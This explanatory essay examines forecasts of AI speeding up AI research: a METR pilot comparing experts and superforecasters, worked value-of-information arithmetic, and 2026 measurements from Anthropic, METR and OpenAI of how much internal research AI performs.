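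The month-long projects bring the two medians from 12 points apart to 2.5. METR concludes that observing whether AI becomes competitive on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But that is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave it a 30% chance of succeeding. Because conditional forecasts have to average back to the original one, failure would move them apart:

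| | Now | If AI succeeds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 3.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

The two groups here give the milestone the same probability, unlike Blake and Yael in the 2023 dispute, so the average of the last two gaps, weighted 30 to 70, is again 12 points. These figures are only a guide because the averaging rule may not hold exactly for medians.

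The experts' median forecast hardly moved, which is odd. They may have expected AI to succeed anyway, or some may have raised their forecasts while others lowered them. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so large changes by the other six can leave it almost unchanged.

The groups disagreed more under a third assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration of AI progress more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They could accept that AI can do a researcher's job and still expect something else, such as a shortage of computing power, to limit progress.

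### Why an expected milestone carries little information

The pilot also included a question about AI scoring 1.4 on RE-Bench. Neither group thought this result would tell them much, mainly because many participants already expected it by 2027. One participant called "superhuman coding" essentially the baseline scenario.

Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance, and would lower this to 2% if AI failed to reach some milestone. How far the forecast rises if AI does reach it depends on how likely she thought that was. For a 95% chance, the forecast after success must satisfy:

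0.95 × *x* + 0.05 × 2% = 20%, so *x* ≈ 20.9%

The same calculation for less expected milestones gives:

| Chance of reaching the milestone | Acceleration forecast if AI reaches it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20.9% | 2% |
| 50% | 38% | 2% |
| 30% | 62% | 2% |

With the 95% milestone, success raises the forecast by less than one percentage point. Failure lowers it by 18 points, but she thinks failure has only a one in 20 chance of happening. The question therefore has a low value of information, the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used to rank cruxes. Even if failure ruled out acceleration completely, rather than leaving a 2% chance, success could raise the forecast to at most 20% / 0.95 ≈ 21.1%.

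How much a forecaster learns from a milestone also depends on what they expected. Someone who had given AI a 10% chance of reaching 1.4 could learn a lot from its success. A result that should change a sceptic's mind may therefore seem unremarkable to AI companies and safety researchers, and both sides can be reasoning well.

RE-Bench moved forecasts little partly because participants expected high scores, but also because some doubted how much those scores would show about real research. One participant put the chance of reaching 1.4 at 50% or more, so a high score could still have been a surprise. But this person thought developers would train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, and that a high score might therefore not carry over to other work. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter for speeding up research. Even a surprisingly high score is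 weak evidence of acceleration if it is about as likely without acceleration as with it.

Evaluators who want their results to change minds should therefore build tests whose results informed people disagree about in advance. Tests that everyone expects models to pass can still be useful, because a failure would suggest that progress had stalled.

### From faster progress to harm

The participants also estimated the probability of four extreme events, which METR chose as signs of explosive growth or instability. The events included global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

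This gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. They raised their forecasts by similar factors, but the superforecasters started so low that their forecasts rose only slightly in absolute terms. For example, if the assumption tripled both forecasts, 0.4% would become 1.2% and 18% would become 54%.

In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that developers had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether acceleration implied AGI. Even if it did, they expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent such extreme events.

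As in the 2023 dispute, most of the disagreement is about the last step from capability to harm. The forecasters disagreed even when told to assume that AI progress had already sped up, so a better version of RE-Bench could not settle the matter. A more useful question would be about AI's effects outside the laboratory, such as how quickly companies can build power plants when AI does the engineering.

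The choice of events may exaggerate the gap. Energy use depends on factories, fuel and construction, so someone could expect AI to transform science and politics and still think it absurd that world energy consumption would double in a year. A question about new weapons spreading or governments losing control of AI systems might have produced a different gap.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. With eight experts and ten superforecasters, one unusual participant can shift a median, and on several questions the participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The organisers invited the experts for technical experience in AI or experience forecasting it, and only five of the eight had a relevant graduate degree or research experience in machine learning, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Participants also seem to have interpreted some terms differently. The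 acceleration question would be hard to resolve because no single test can compare a 2018 model with a 2028 one, so its definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge how much more economically valuable the newer model is.

### What the 2026 measures add

The pilot's participants were imagining future evidence, but by autumn 2026 companies had begun to publish data on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for this and estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

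IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

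A share of the work is not a speed. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of a fixed amount of work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.26, the speed-up is at most 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35, even if Claude does its part instantly. AI would have to do at least two thirds of the work to triple the speed this way. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest. If that help made another 64% of the work one and a half times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 1.9. The effect could also be smaller, because some of the tasks Claude leads may be ones that nobody would have done before, and researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. The index also depends on the reliability of the Claude model that does the rating.

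METR tried to measure speed more directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study used only one task, which had a clear score, and it compared two AI models, so it didn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

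METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most closely matches the pilot's question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

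| | The pilot's condition | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Effective compute | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Baseline | 2018 to 2023 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Period measured | Any two years before 2029 | About one year, from October 2025 |
| Whose progress | Not limited to one company | Anthropic's |
| Acceleration | At least 3 | About 2 |

These differences mean the estimate cannot simply be read as two thirds of the way to the pilot's event. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. But progress may already have been faster in METR's baseline period than in the pilot's, in which case doubling it would be a larger increase than doubling the pilot's baseline rate.

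The measure also favours tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to other work. OpenAI's internal data are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, but expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

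Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. For September, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores and about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work, a ratio of 133. When he compares the same models, the ratio is 33. As he discusses, part of this gap may come from tasks that no one could have completed as written. If a fifth of real requests are unclear or impossible, a model can't exceed 80% success even on short ones. His comparison is therefore better evidence that real work is messy than that the models are 33 times weaker than they seem.

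None of the pilot's more informative milestones has clearly been reached. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, could fully automate AI research. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow from a working week to a working month in about seven and a half months, which would be by mid-2027. But a 50% success rate on month-long tasks with checkable answers would be a lesser achievement than beating researchers on open-ended projects.

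Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for acceleration either. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the public version of its August risk report, saying it could help other developers. In that version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. METR, which also read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

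The pilot's question stays open until 2029, and the last period that could count begins in January 2027. Even if the whole field had moved at twice the old pace in 2026, it would have to move at four times the old pace in 2027 to average three times the old pace over those two years.
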